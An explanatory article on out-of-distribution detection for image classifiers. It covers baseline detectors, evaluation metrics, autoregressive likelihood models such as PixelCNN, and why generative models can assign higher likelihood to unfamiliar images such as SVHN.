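# Generative approaches to out-of-distribution detection: autoregressive likelihoods and GAN-made boundary outliers

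## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is a detector judged?

Out-of-distribution detection is the problem of recognising when an input to a machine-learning model does not resemble its training data. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which divide a total probability of 100% among a fixed list of classes for every image. The list has no entry for "none of these", so a network that classifies handwritten digits will label a photograph of a dog or an image of television static as a digit.

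A digit classifier may well assign high probability to a digit even when the image doesn't contain one. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then gave it images of random noise and of letters from printed typefaces. The network's probability for its chosen digit averaged 91% on the noise and 92% on the letters. It misclassified only 1.69% of genuine test digits, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

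Part of the cause is softmax, the function that turns a network's raw class scores, its logits, into probabilities. With logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ for $K$ classes, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\sum_{j} \exp(f_j)}.$$

Because the exponential grows fast, adding 3 to one logit multiplies that class's odds against any other by about 20. A modest, accidental lead in the raw scores can therefore produce a probability close to 1.

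Hendrycks and Gimpel give the example of a diagnostic model that returns a confident answer for a case it should have passed to a doctor. Nobody notices the error because nothing marks the case as unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) makes the same point about vehicles and robots. Engineers argue that such a system is safe under a stated range of conditions, called its operational design domain. The argument doesn't hold outside those conditions, so the system has to detect when it has left them. A car that detects this in time can at least hand control back to a human.

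### What counts as out of distribution

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. OOD inputs are also called outliers.

"A different source" is loose. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition in earlier work, so they supplied one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark. A distribution is OOD if it hardly overlaps the training distribution: for any fraction below 1, some region contains more than that fraction of its probability and practically none of the training distribution's. The definition applies to pairs of an input and its label. A picture of a car is OOD for an animal classifier because that picture with the label "car" never occurs in the animal data. The pixels need not look unusual, but a generative model of images alone can use only the pixels.

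In semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that the classifier does not have. In covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct labels stay the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. Zhang and colleagues reserve OOD for unseen classes, so they count a blurred dog as ID because the classifier should still call it a dog. Hodge and colleagues use the term more broadly. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside the domain of a car developed for the European market. A rare European sign with only a few training images lies inside the domain, but the model may never have learned it. A safety engineer would want to know about both. An alarm on a strange-looking member of a known class is therefore a mistake under the narrower definition but a success under the broader one, so a detection rate means little unless one knows which definition the experimenters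 used.

Neighbouring fields have similar names. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes open-set recognition as a setting in which experimenters hold back some classes of a data set and test on them. Novelty detection treats all the training data as one normal class, and anomaly detection also allows for a few abnormal items in that data. Researchers often use methods from one field in another, though the tests differ.

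Experimenters seldom collect outliers specially. They take one public data set as ID and another, with no classes in common, as OOD. Five image sets recur:

- CIFAR-10: small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes of animals and vehicles, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-100: photographs of the same size and number, in 100 other classes, some of them close to CIFAR-10's (pickup trucks against trucks, for example).
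- SVHN: colour images of house numbers, also 32 by 32 pixels, with the ten digits as classes.
- MNIST: greyscale handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- Fashion-MNIST: greyscale pictures of clothing and shoes in the same format as MNIST.

The difficulty of the task depends on which ID and outlier data sets are paired. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, separates near outliers, which differ from the ID data only in meaning, from far outliers, which also differ plainly in style or subject. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is near and SVHN and MNIST are far. For an MNIST classifier, Fashion-MNIST counts as near because the two share a plain background, even though people can easily tell clothing from digits. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues could not separate near from far by meaning, so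 they sorted the outlier sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Outlier sets can also overlap with the ID data. Before using Tiny ImageNet as an outlier set for CIFAR-10, they had to remove 1,203 images whose content overlapped with CIFAR.

### A score and a threshold

Almost every detector has the same two parts. A scoring function $S$ gives each input $x$ a number, and a threshold $\lambda$ turns the number into a decision:

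$$x \text{ is OOD if } S(x) \ge \lambda, \text{ and ID otherwise.}$$

Here a high score $S$ means the input is suspected of being OOD. Many authors use the opposite sign and call the result a confidence score, but the two conventions are equivalent. Setting the threshold $\lambda$ doesn't require outliers, because an engineer can run the detector on held-out ID data and choose $\lambda$ so that, say, 95% of it passes. Research therefore focuses on designing $S$. Five simple scores serve as baselines for more elaborate ones.

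Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the baseline Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed. It takes the classifier's highest class probability and treats a low value as a sign of an outlier. It needs no extra training or second model.

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which makes two changes to MSP. It divides the logits by a constant called the temperature, as large as 1,000 in the paper's experiments, and it shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. The shift tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of outliers, which makes the two groups easier to separate.

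The Mahalanobis detector uses the network's internal features, the numbers it computes just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The score of an input with features $f(x)$ is its distance to the closest class, $\min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu_c)$. This distance gives less weight to directions in which the training features vary a lot.

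That formula assumes that each class forms a roughly Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this assumption on their networks' features and found that it did not hold. Their detector avoids the assumption by scaling all feature vectors to length one and scoring an input by its distance to the $k$-th nearest training example, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10.

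Ensembles detect out-of-distribution inputs through disagreement between networks. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several copies of a network, five by default, from different random starting points and average their predicted probabilities. When the copies predict different classes, the average is spread more evenly across the classes, and this happens more often on unfamiliar inputs.

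Unlike these yardsticks, Outlier Exposure (OE) requires outliers during training. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) trains the detector against a large and varied collection of real outliers, different from those in the test. For a classifier, it adds a term to the training loss that pulls the predicted probabilities on these outliers towards an even spread over all classes. For CIFAR-10, the outliers were miscellaneous small images from the web. The hope is that a classifier that has learned to be unsure about many kinds of outliers will also be unsure about new kinds. OE is the obvious rival to any method that generates outliers, because real ones can often be downloaded instead.

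### How to measure success

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of outliers caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input, so perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%.

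Take eight inputs, four of each kind, with these scores:

- ID: 0.05, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60
- OOD: 0.30, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90

Pairing each of the 4 outliers with each of the 4 ID inputs gives 16 pairs. The outlier at 0.30 scores higher than two of the ID inputs (0.05 and 0.20), and the other three outliers score higher than all four. The outlier therefore has the higher score in 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 pairs, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 87.5%.

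AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the digit network from the beginning can be overconfident and still useful. Its average confidence on random noise was 91%, yet Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained an AUROC of 90% from MSP because real digits usually received an even higher probability. An AUROC below 50% means that outliers tend to be scored as more normal than the ID data, which sometimes happens with the likelihoods of generative models.

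AUROC does not depend on how rare outliers are. Suppose one input in a hundred is an outlier, and a detector flags 95% of outliers and 10% of ID inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, it correctly flags 95 outliers and wrongly flags 990 ID inputs. Some authors therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the proportion of outliers in the test.

A user has to pick one threshold, so most papers also report a figure at a fixed operating point, but they define it differently. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), who introduced GAN-made outliers for this purpose in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, set the threshold so that 95% of ID inputs are accepted and report the share of outliers detected. Liang and colleagues set the threshold the same way but report the share of outliers missed, which they call the false positive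 rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR95. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same name for the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to detect 95% of outliers.

On the eight scores above, where 95% of a group of four has to mean all four, the three conventions give three different numbers:

| Source | Fixed | Reported | Better if | Eight-score example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
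| Lee and colleagues (2017) | 95% of ID inputs kept | outliers caught | higher | 75% |
| Liang and colleagues | 95% of ID inputs kept | outliers missed | lower | 25% |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 95% of outliers caught | ID inputs flagged | lower | 50% |

The first two rows always add up to 100%, so a reader can calculate either from the other, but can't calculate the third from them. In the example, catching a single outlier, the one at 0.30, requires a threshold so low that half the ID inputs raise false alarms. At a higher threshold, the same detector catches three outliers in four with no false alarms.

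Papers also differ in the data they use for tuning. Liang and colleagues tuned ODIN's temperature and nudge, and Lee and colleagues their training settings, on 1,000 images from each outlier set used in their tests. Someone who deploys a classifier has no such sample of the outliers to come, so these results are probably optimistic. It is unclear by how much, since Liang and colleagues report that the choice of outlier set for tuning seems to matter little for ODIN. Hendrycks and colleagues did not tune on the test outliers, so they say their results are not directly comparable with either paper's. Zhang and colleagues now provide separate outliers for tuning, from classes that do not appear in the test.

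### Where the generative methods fit

Researchers first studied OOD detection on small networks, but it remains a problem for large models. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large models for text, images and video, lists distribution shift among nine main concerns and has a separate section on OOD detection. Researchers have not yet settled on a detector. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports tests of 21 detectors on 56 networks that had the same architecture and differed only in their training. Many of the detectors did worse when the training departed from the standard recipe, and a network's accuracy on its own classes did not reliably predict how well detectors would work on it.

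In *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) sort methods by whether they change training or use an already trained model unchanged. Among the methods that change training and use only in-distribution (ID) data, several groups rely on generative models, which model what the data look like. Some use the model to reconstruct each input and measure how much the copy differs from the original. Two other approaches use generative models without reconstructing the input.

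One generative approach models how probable each input is. An autoregressive model predicts each element of an input, such as a pixel or a letter, from the elements before it. The product of these predicted probabilities is the input's likelihood. A model trained on ID data should assign a low likelihood to inputs unlike those data, so the detector flags any input whose likelihood falls below a threshold. This approach doesn't need class labels or outliers.

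The other approach keeps the classifier and generates outliers to train it on. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces samples, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish them from real data. Training the two against each other normally yields samples that resemble the data. Lee and colleagues changed the generator's objective so that it would produce samples at the sparse edge of the data instead, and they trained the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes on those samples. They hoped that a classifier that is unsure along the whole edge would also be unsure about everything beyond it.

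## How does an autoregressive model score an input?

An autoregressive model can multiply its predictions into a likelihood because of the chain rule of probability. For an input made up of elements $x_1, \dots, x_D$, which may be letters, words or pixel values, the rule is

$$p(x) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots p(x_D \mid x_1, \dots, x_{D-1}).$$

This is exact for every distribution and every ordering of the elements, so working one element at a time involves no approximation. A neural network supplies the factors. Given the earlier elements, it outputs a probability for each value that the next one could take. With thousands of elements the product is too small for a computer to store, so programs add logarithms instead:

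$$\log p(x) = \sum_{d=1}^{D} \log p(x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1}).$$

The simplest detector uses $S(x) = -\log p(x)$ as its outlier score.

Take a sequence of four DNA letters, and suppose the model gives the letters that actually occur these probabilities:

| Letter | Probability given the earlier letters | Bits ($-\log_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| A | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| T | 0.8 | 0.32 |
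| C | 0.1 | 3.32 |

The product is 0.01, and the bits add up to 6.64. The last letter contributes half of that total because the model gave it a low probability. Dividing by four gives 1.66 bits per symbol. Language researchers often report the perplexity instead, which is $2^{1.66} = 3.16$. This means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 3.16 equally likely letters. Guessing uniformly among four letters would give 2 bits per symbol, or a perplexity of 4.

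For images, the same average is called bits per dimension, where a dimension is one colour value of one pixel. A 32-by-32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions. Dividing by the length does not change the ranking of images of equal size, but it matters for text, where a long sentence has a lower total probability than a short one because it multiplies more factors.

Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the average log-likelihood of the training data as high as possible. As Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, set out, this brings the model $p_\theta$ as close as it can get to the true distribution $p^*$, when closeness means the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

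$$\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big] - H(p^*).$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ is fixed by the data, so only the first term can change. That term is an average over only the training data, so it doesn't include unfamiliar inputs. The only direct limit on their likelihood is that all the probabilities must add up to one.

### Pixels in order

An image has no natural first element, so the designer has to choose an order. In *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks*, Van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu (2016) ordered the pixels row by row from the top left, and the colours within each pixel from red to green to blue. They treated each colour value as one of 256 separate symbols and predicted it with a softmax. Their paper introduced two networks, PixelRNN and PixelCNN. OOD researchers mostly use PixelCNN and its descendants.

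PixelCNN is a convolutional network, which means that each layer slides a small grid of weights, a filter, across the image. An ordinary filter would cover the pixel to be predicted and the ones after it, and the network could then simply copy the answer. PixelCNN prevents this by multiplying the filter by a mask of zeros and ones. For a 3-by-3 filter on a greyscale image, the masks are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

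The first layer uses mask A, which blocks the current pixel as well as the later ones. Deeper layers use mask B, which allows the current position because the feature there was computed only from earlier pixels. In colour images, the masks also let a pixel's green value depend on its red value, and its blue value on both.

Stacking small masked filters leaves a blind spot above and to the right of the current pixel. This blind spot can take up a quarter of the area the network could otherwise use. *Conditional Image Generation with PixelCNN Decoders* (van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues, 2016) removed it by running two stacks of layers, one for the rows above and one for the current row, and also added multiplicative gates. The resulting Gated PixelCNN nearly matched PixelRNN on CIFAR-10 and took less than half as long to train.

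PixelCNN++ is the version that Salimans, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *PixelCNN++*, built, and its main change is in the output. A 256-way softmax has no built-in notion that brightness 128 is close to 127. The network has to learn this from data, and in the extreme case it learns to give zero probability to a value that never occurs in training. PixelCNN++ instead assumes a smooth underlying brightness that the camera or file format has rounded to a whole number. It models this brightness as a mixture of $K$ bell-shaped logistic curves with weights $\pi_i$, centres $\mu_i$ and widths $s_i$. The probability of a value $v$ is the area under the mixture between $v - 0.5$ and $v + 0.5$:

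$$P(v) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi_i \left[ \sigma\!\left(\frac{v + 0.5 - \mu_i}{s_i}\right) - \sigma\!\left(\frac{v - 0.5 - \mu_i}{s_i}\right) \right],$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At 0 and 255 the area extends to infinity, which suits photographs because pure white is much more common in them than almost-white. About five curves are enough. The network then outputs some 50 numbers per pixel where the softmax needed 768. PixelCNN++ also predicts the three colours of a pixel together, with only a simple linear dependence between them, and it processes the image at several resolutions.

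These are the published results on CIFAR-10 test images. The last row comes from *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, and is for a later model that adds self-attention, which lets it use distant pixels directly. The right-hand column shows each result multiplied by 3,072.

| Model | Bits per dimension | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|
| Every value equally likely | 8.00 | 24,576 |
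| Single multivariate Gaussian | 4.70 | 14,438 |
| PixelCNN | 3.14 | 9,646 |
| Gated PixelCNN | 3.03 | 9,308 |
| PixelRNN | 3.00 | 9,216 |
| PixelCNN++ | 2.92 | 8,970 |
| With self-attention | 2.85 | 8,755 |

Bits per dimension also measure compression. An ideal file format based on PixelCNN++ would need an average of 2.92 bits for each colour value. Small differences in bits per dimension correspond to large differences in the probability of a whole image. The 0.22-bit difference between PixelCNN and PixelCNN++ makes an average test image $2^{676}$ times as probable under PixelCNN++ as under PixelCNN.

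Very little of this total depends on what the picture shows. Naming one of 1,000 equally common classes takes about 10 bits, or 0.003 bits per dimension. When van den Oord, Espeholt and colleagues gave their model the class of each ImageNet picture, its samples looked much better but its likelihood hardly changed. When Salimans and colleagues limited each prediction to a window of 15 by 8 pixels, their model still reached 3.03 bits per dimension, as good as Gated PixelCNN, although its samples had no overall structure. A model can evidently get most of its likelihood from how neighbouring pixels relate, which is worrying if it is meant to detect new kinds of object.

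### DNA, text and image tokens

The same sum works for any sequence of discrete symbols. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, scored bacterial DNA with an LSTM, a recurrent network that moves along the sequence and updates a running summary of the letters so far. At each position it outputs a probability for each of A, C, G and T. Most current language models are transformers, which compute the output at each position as a weighted mixture of information from other positions. A causal mask sets the weights of later positions to zero, which serves the same purpose as the masked filters in PixelCNN.

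Scoring an image is much faster than generating one. All the pixel values are already known, and the masks ensure that each prediction depends only on earlier values, so the network can compute all 3,072 predictions for a CIFAR-sized image in a single forward pass. The program then looks up the probability of each actual value. To generate an image, the program has to draw each value before the network can predict the next, so PixelCNN needs 3,072 passes. PixelCNN++ needs 1,024 because it handles whole pixels. A recurrent network has to work through the sequence in order even when scoring, but it does so only once. A detector never generates images, so slow sampling does not affect its speed.

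More recent autoregressive image models usually predict tokens rather than pixels. A separate network, a quantised autoencoder, first compresses the image into a short sequence of these tokens, which are entries in a learned codebook. Visual autoregressive (VAR) models arrange the tokens in maps of increasing resolution and predict each map from the coarser ones. Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025), in *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*, used a model that represents an image as 680 tokens. They computed the image's likelihood under each candidate class, with one forward pass per class, and chose the class with the highest likelihood. Diffusion models, the main alternative, typically need dozens to hundreds of evaluations, which only approximate the likelihood.

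However, such a model scores the token sequence, and similar images can have very different tokens. When Chen and colleagues added a little noise to the autoencoder's features, the decoded image looked practically the same, but 69% of its tokens changed and the likelihood shifted noticeably. Averaging over several noisy versions made their classifier more accurate. An OOD detector built on tokens would presumably have the same instability.

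### The case for a likelihood threshold

This use of density is older than any of these networks. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) addressed a problem for industrial users, who could not show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine operation. Bishop considered novel inputs an important source of error, so he proposed a quantitative measure of novelty and tested it on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Later researchers adopted a version that fits a density model to the training inputs and refuses to predict wherever the density is too low, because the classifier has probably seen too few examples there to be trusted.

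That is a plausible reason to distrust the classifier. It doesn't show that density is the best way to tell two sources of data apart, and statistics has a precise answer to that question. Suppose ID inputs come from a distribution $p_{\text{in}}$ and outliers from $p_{\text{out}}$, and suppose both are known. The Neyman–Pearson lemma states that the best test thresholds the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

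and flags inputs for which it is low. "Best" means that no other test catches more outliers at the same rate of false alarms. The reasoning resembles spending a budget. Flagging an input $x$ uses up $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ of the permitted false alarms and catches $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ of the outliers, so one should start with the inputs that catch the most per false alarm and stop when the budget runs out. Since this holds at every false-alarm rate, the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) points out.

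A density model trained on ID data supplies only the numerator of the likelihood ratio. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) notes that the denominator is hard to obtain because nobody knows what the outliers will be. The Neyman–Pearson lemma also doesn't help when "outlier" means anything other than ID data, because it compares two fully specified distributions. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020) explains that no single test is the most powerful against such an open-ended set of alternatives.

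When, then, is it safe to leave out the denominator? Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked this out. Since only the ranking matters for AUROC, density is optimal if it ranks inputs as the ratio does. That requires $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$ to be a function $g$ of the density alone, or

$$p_{\text{out}}(x) = p_{\text{in}}(x)\, g\big(p_{\text{in}}(x)\big),$$

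with $g$ falling as the density rises. Any two inputs that are equally probable under the training distribution must therefore be equally probable as outliers. The obvious way to satisfy this is to make $p_{\text{out}}$ a constant $c$, with outliers spread uniformly over the input space. Then the ratio is $p_{\text{in}}(x)/c$, and thresholding it is the same as thresholding $p_{\text{in}}(x)$.

Uniformity is sufficient but not necessary, since outliers with a density proportional to $\sqrt{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$ would also work. But it is hard to think of a reason why real outliers should follow a flattened copy of the training distribution, so in practice the argument for using density depends on the uniform assumption. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) had already observed that most work on novelty detection makes this assumption without mentioning it.

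### What uniform outliers would look like

The assumption that outliers are uniformly distributed is strange for images. If every array of pixel values is equally likely, each value is an independent random number, and almost every draw looks like television static. Density is the ideal score for separating photographs from static. But the usual tests of likelihood use house numbers or handwritten digits as outliers. These occupy a tiny, highly structured part of the space, and the result gives no guarantee for them. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a density threshold can do arbitrarily badly when outliers are far from uniform and overlap with the normal data.

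A world with only four possible inputs is enough to show the effect:

| Input | ID | Uniform outliers | Concentrated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| c | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| d | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Density ranks d as the most suspicious, then c, b and a. This ranking gives an AUROC of 69% against the uniform outliers, counting ties as half, and no score can do better. It gives 42.5%, worse than guessing, against the concentrated outliers, most of which land on the most common normal input. Ranking by the likelihood ratio would move a up to second place and reach 64% on those outliers. Better training would not help, because the density model here is already perfect.

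Blanchard and colleagues offer a way round the missing denominator for someone who has a batch of unlabelled inputs from actual use. If a fraction $\pi$ of the batch are outliers, its density is $p_{\text{mix}} = (1-\pi)\,p_{\text{in}} + \pi\,p_{\text{out}}$, and dividing by $p_{\text{in}}$ gives

$$\frac{p_{\text{mix}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = (1-\pi) + \pi\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}.$$

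The left side increases with the ideal ratio, so a classifier trained to tell the batch from the training data approximates the optimal test, whatever the outliers are. But the classifier needs enough outliers in the batch to learn from, so it can't be used to detect the first outlier a system receives.

"Uniform" also depends on how the input is represented. If a change of coordinates stretches part of the space to three times its length, the density there falls to a third, although the inputs and their probabilities stay the same. Rescaling alone can therefore move an input from high density to low density. Smola, Song and Teo (2009), in *Relative Novelty Detection*, raised this dependence as a problem for all methods that look for low density. The likelihood ratio is unaffected because the stretching divides both densities by the same factor. Models of discrete pixel values avoid this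 form of the problem, since renaming the values doesn't change their probabilities, but the choice of representation still matters because outliers spread evenly over token sequences would not be spread evenly over pixel arrays.

Järve and colleagues find this somewhat encouraging. They suspect that there is always a transformation that makes the outliers uniform, and they went on to test densities computed on a classifier's internal features. But even if they are right, finding the transformation seems to require knowing how the outliers are distributed, which is unknown.

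## Why can unfamiliar images score higher than the training data?

A density threshold fails badly on some cases that look easy. Nalisnick and colleagues found that generative models trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers from SVHN than to their own training images. Models trained on Fashion-MNIST's clothes did the same with digits from MNIST. Researchers call this the likelihood paradox.

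Most of the published numbers come from Glow, a normalising flow. A flow passes an image $x$ through an invertible network $f$, and training pushes the outputs towards a standard Gaussian distribution $p_Z$. The log-density of the image is then

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The second term, the volume term, corrects for how much the network stretches the space around $x$. Like an autoregressive model, a flow gives an exact likelihood, but it models continuous values, so experimenters add a little noise to the whole-number pixels.

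| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, training | 2.902 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST, test | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST, test | 1.833 |

Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. The difference between CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images is 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 values, or about 3,300 bits per image. For the smaller greyscale images, the difference is 1.125 bits for each of 784 pixels, or about 880 bits per image.

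The whole distribution of SVHN scores had shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images did not cause the result. The same shift appeared with a gated PixelCNN and with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that generates images from a compressed code and gives only an approximate likelihood. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference, and SVHN scored higher at every point in training.

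The effect runs in one direction. A Glow trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 a lower likelihood than SVHN. *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues, 2020) reports AUROC for both directions. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the outliers, AUROC was 8.8% for Glow and 12.6% for PixelCNN++ (Ren and colleagues had obtained about 9% for PixelCNN++). With the data sets swapped, it was 98.3% and 97.9%. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, whose images are about equally complicated, both models scored 51.7%, little better than guessing.

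Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would turn an AUROC of 8.8% into 91.2%, but that rule would fail on other outliers. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports that the likelihood of a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST gave an AUROC of 16.5% against MNIST, but 99.8% against SVHN and 100% against CIFAR-10 and random noise. The paradox evidently concerns outliers that are simpler than the training data. In the extreme case, the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave a plain grey image only 0.589 bits per dimension, against 15.8 for random noise.

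### An unusually easy set of house numbers

Much of this evidence uses SVHN, but Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) found in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* that its official training and test images do not seem to come from the same distribution. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images by the features that a trained classifier computes from them. The distance between two random sets of 10,000 SVHN training images was 3.3, but the distance between a set of training images and a set of test images was 16.7. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2.

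The SVHN test images are also easier to model than the training images. A diffusion model and a VAE trained on SVHN both gave the test images a higher likelihood, although training raises the likelihood of the training images only. Classification loss hardly changed when Xiao and colleagues mixed the two sets and split them again, which may be why nobody had noticed the mismatch. They recommend the new split, SVHN-Remix, for everything except classification.

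Nalisnick and colleagues scored the official SVHN test images, so this mismatch probably accounts for part of the 1.075-bit gap. It may also make detectors trained on SVHN look better than they are, since their ID test images are unusually likely. But it can't fully explain the paradox, which also occurs without SVHN, both with Fashion-MNIST and MNIST and with flows trained on ImageNet and tested on photographs of celebrities.

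### Smaller variance around the same mean

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term because it was much higher for SVHN, while the Gaussian term was slightly lower. So they built a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, but SVHN still received the higher likelihood.

This constant-volume model is simple enough to analyse. Let $p^*$ be the training distribution and $q$ the outlier distribution, with covariance matrices $\Sigma_{p^*}$ and $\Sigma_q$, and suppose they share a mean $x_0$. Approximating the log-density near $x_0$ by a quadratic gives

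$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)] \approx \tfrac12 \operatorname{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\right\}.$$

Near a peak the curvature $\nabla^2 \log p$ is negative, so outliers that vary less than the training data get a higher average likelihood. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have similar means, but SVHN varies less. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the variances of red, green and blue are 0.050, 0.053 and 0.054 in SVHN and 0.062, 0.059 and 0.068 in CIFAR-10. For a constant-volume Glow, the formula therefore predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, whatever the network's weights. Nalisnick and colleagues describe SVHN as sitting inside CIFAR-10. They also found that pulling pixel values towards middle grey, which shrinks the variance, raised the likelihood of both data sets, as this account predicts.

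They admit that the approximation is crude, and a later test supports this. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) added a little Gaussian noise to SVHN images. The pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, yet the images' likelihood under Glow fell below CIFAR-10's. (The paper gives the noise variance as 0.0064, but the rise in pixel variance fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, or about 1.6 brightness levels out of 255.) Lu, Hao and Chen conclude that differences in variance cannot explain the paradox.

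That seems right for the variance of each colour taken as a whole. The general formula holds up better, because curvature can differ enormously between directions. Neighbouring pixels are usually alike, so images vary a lot in overall brightness and very little in fine speckle. This noise would lower a Gaussian log-density by about 0.0005 bits in a direction where training images had a standard deviation of 0.25, and by 1.2 bits where the standard deviation was 0.005. In *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) describe this sensitivity to low-variance directions as a general weakness of likelihood-based detection, since such directions may reveal little about an image's overall structure.

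### Dense regions that produce no samples

A point can have high density and still practically never occur. In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 independent coordinates, as many as a small colour image has values, the densest point is the centre, where every coordinate is zero. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates that average 1 each, so it is close to 3,072. The distance is therefore about 55.4, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7.

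Density falls with distance $r$ from the centre as $e^{-r^2/2}$, but the volume at that distance grows as $r^{3071}$. Up to a distance of about 55.4, the volume grows faster than the density falls. The chance that a sample lands within half that distance is below $10^{-424}$, although the density at the centre is about 2,200 bits higher than at an ordinary sample.

If outliers come from a second Gaussian with the same centre and half the standard deviation, they lie about 27.7 from the centre, and their log-density under the first Gaussian is on average 1,662 bits higher than that of its own samples. Flagging low-density inputs as outliers would then give an AUROC of almost 0%, even with a perfect model. Checking whether an input lies at the first Gaussian's usual distance from the centre would separate the two groups almost without error.

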